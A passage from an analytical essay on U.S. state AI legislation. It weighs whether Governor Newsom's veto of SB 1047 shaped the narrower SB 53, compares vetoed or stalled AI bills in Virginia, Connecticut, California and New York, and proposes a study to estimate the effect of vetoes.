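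All three are plausible for SB 53. Wiener's remark that liability "didn't fly" suggests learning, and his work with the governor's office suggests anticipation. Newsom's demand for evidence, which the panel then supplied, suggests that he might have vetoed even SB 53 if it had reached him in 2024.

The blame-game explanation is much less likely. Newsom was publicly undecided two weeks before the veto, so legislators could not have been sure he would veto the bill. The next bill was weaker and won over some former opponents. Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations". But he then worked with Newsom on a compromise and thanked him for it, instead of sending him the same bill again before an election.

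Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of a session, which fits the uncertainty explanation less well. Theories in which executives veto bills to get better ones predict fewer such vetoes at that point. But Newsom still had two years left in office, so he could expect another bill.

### What happened to other AI bills

The New York and Illinois laws aren't additional independent tests of the veto's effect, because their legislators borrowed so much of SB 53's text. If the veto produced SB 53, it also influenced both of those laws indirectly. Bills on other AI subjects are more independent of SB 53, though less similar to it.

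In March 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094, which would have regulated AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Youngkin was a Republican facing a Democratic legislature, so there is more reason than in California to suspect that legislators passed the bill to have voters blame the governor for vetoing it. The veto stood, and a Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, replaced Youngkin in January 2026. Comparing HB 2094 with a later Virginia bill would not isolate the effect of the veto, because the governor has also changed.

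Connecticut's Senate passed versions of SB 2, which covered similar systems, in 2024 and 2025. Governor Ned Lamont opposed both and the House did not vote on either, so the bill never reached him. The threat of a veto helped stop the bill, but a count of vetoes would miss this case.

California's AB 1064 would have restricted companion chatbots for children. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might amount to a ban on minors using such products, and the bill itself went no further. On the same day he signed SB 243, a less restrictive bill on companion chatbots. The comparison is useful because both bills faced the same governor, legislature and federal pressure. Legislators had finished SB 243 before Newsom vetoed AB 1064, so the veto can't explain why SB 243 was less restrictive. SB 243 also lets people harmed by a violation sue, which suggests that Newsom doesn't reject every kind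 of liability, though a right to sue over specific duties is narrower than SB 1047's general duty of care.

Transparency bills can be vetoed too. In November 2026, Hochul vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that AI output might be inaccurate, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Hochul objected that it would cover artistic work and might violate free-speech protections. One sponsor, Clyde Vanel, thought he had agreed on flexible wording with the industry. He now hopes to negotiate a compromise with the governor in 2027.

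These bills show that governors reject AI regulation for different reasons and that a veto threat can work without a veto. They are weaker evidence of how a vetoed frontier safety bill should change. SB 53's main duties applied to only five Bay Area companies when it passed, according to the San Francisco Public Press, whereas the bills in Virginia and Connecticut would have reached many ordinary employers and lenders, which have different lobbyists and objections.

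States across the country were also moving from comprehensive AI regulation to more targeted laws, according to Tran. The IAPP attributes the difficulties of broad bills to industry resistance and federal discouragement. If this trend would have narrowed SB 53 anyway, a simple comparison with SB 1047 exaggerates the effect of the veto.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could compare bills that governors vetoed with bills that failed for other reasons. AI bills alone would be too few, so the sample would have to include other state technology bills. For each failed bill, they would find the next bill on the same subject and score which provisions survived in it. The scorers should not know whether the first bill was vetoed.

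Suppose 40 percent of liability provisions survived into successor bills after vetoes, and 70 percent did after bills stalled in committee. The stalled bills would show how much lobbying, learning and national trends weaken bills without a veto. The 30-percentage-point difference would be an estimate of the veto's effect.

Two further comparisons would help explain the gap. If the gap was smaller when a new governor took office before the second bill, legislators had probably been responding to what they knew about the previous governor. If provisions criticised in veto messages survived less often than similar, uncriticised provisions in the same bills, the messages probably mattered as well as the vetoes.

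The main difficulty in comparing vetoed bills with stalled ones is that vetoed bills have already passed both chambers and may have stronger support or stricter terms. Researchers would need to match bills on votes, provisions and opponents. They would also need to separate out bills that stalled because of a veto threat, as in Connecticut, or they would underestimate the governor's influence.

Even a good study would give only an average, and SB 53 could be an exception. Dated drafts and messages between Wiener, the companies and the governor's office would be better evidence of who wanted the audits removed. The San Francisco Public Press requested legislative records that might show who had influenced the bill. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited a legal exemption that permits, but does not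 require, the legislature to withhold such records.
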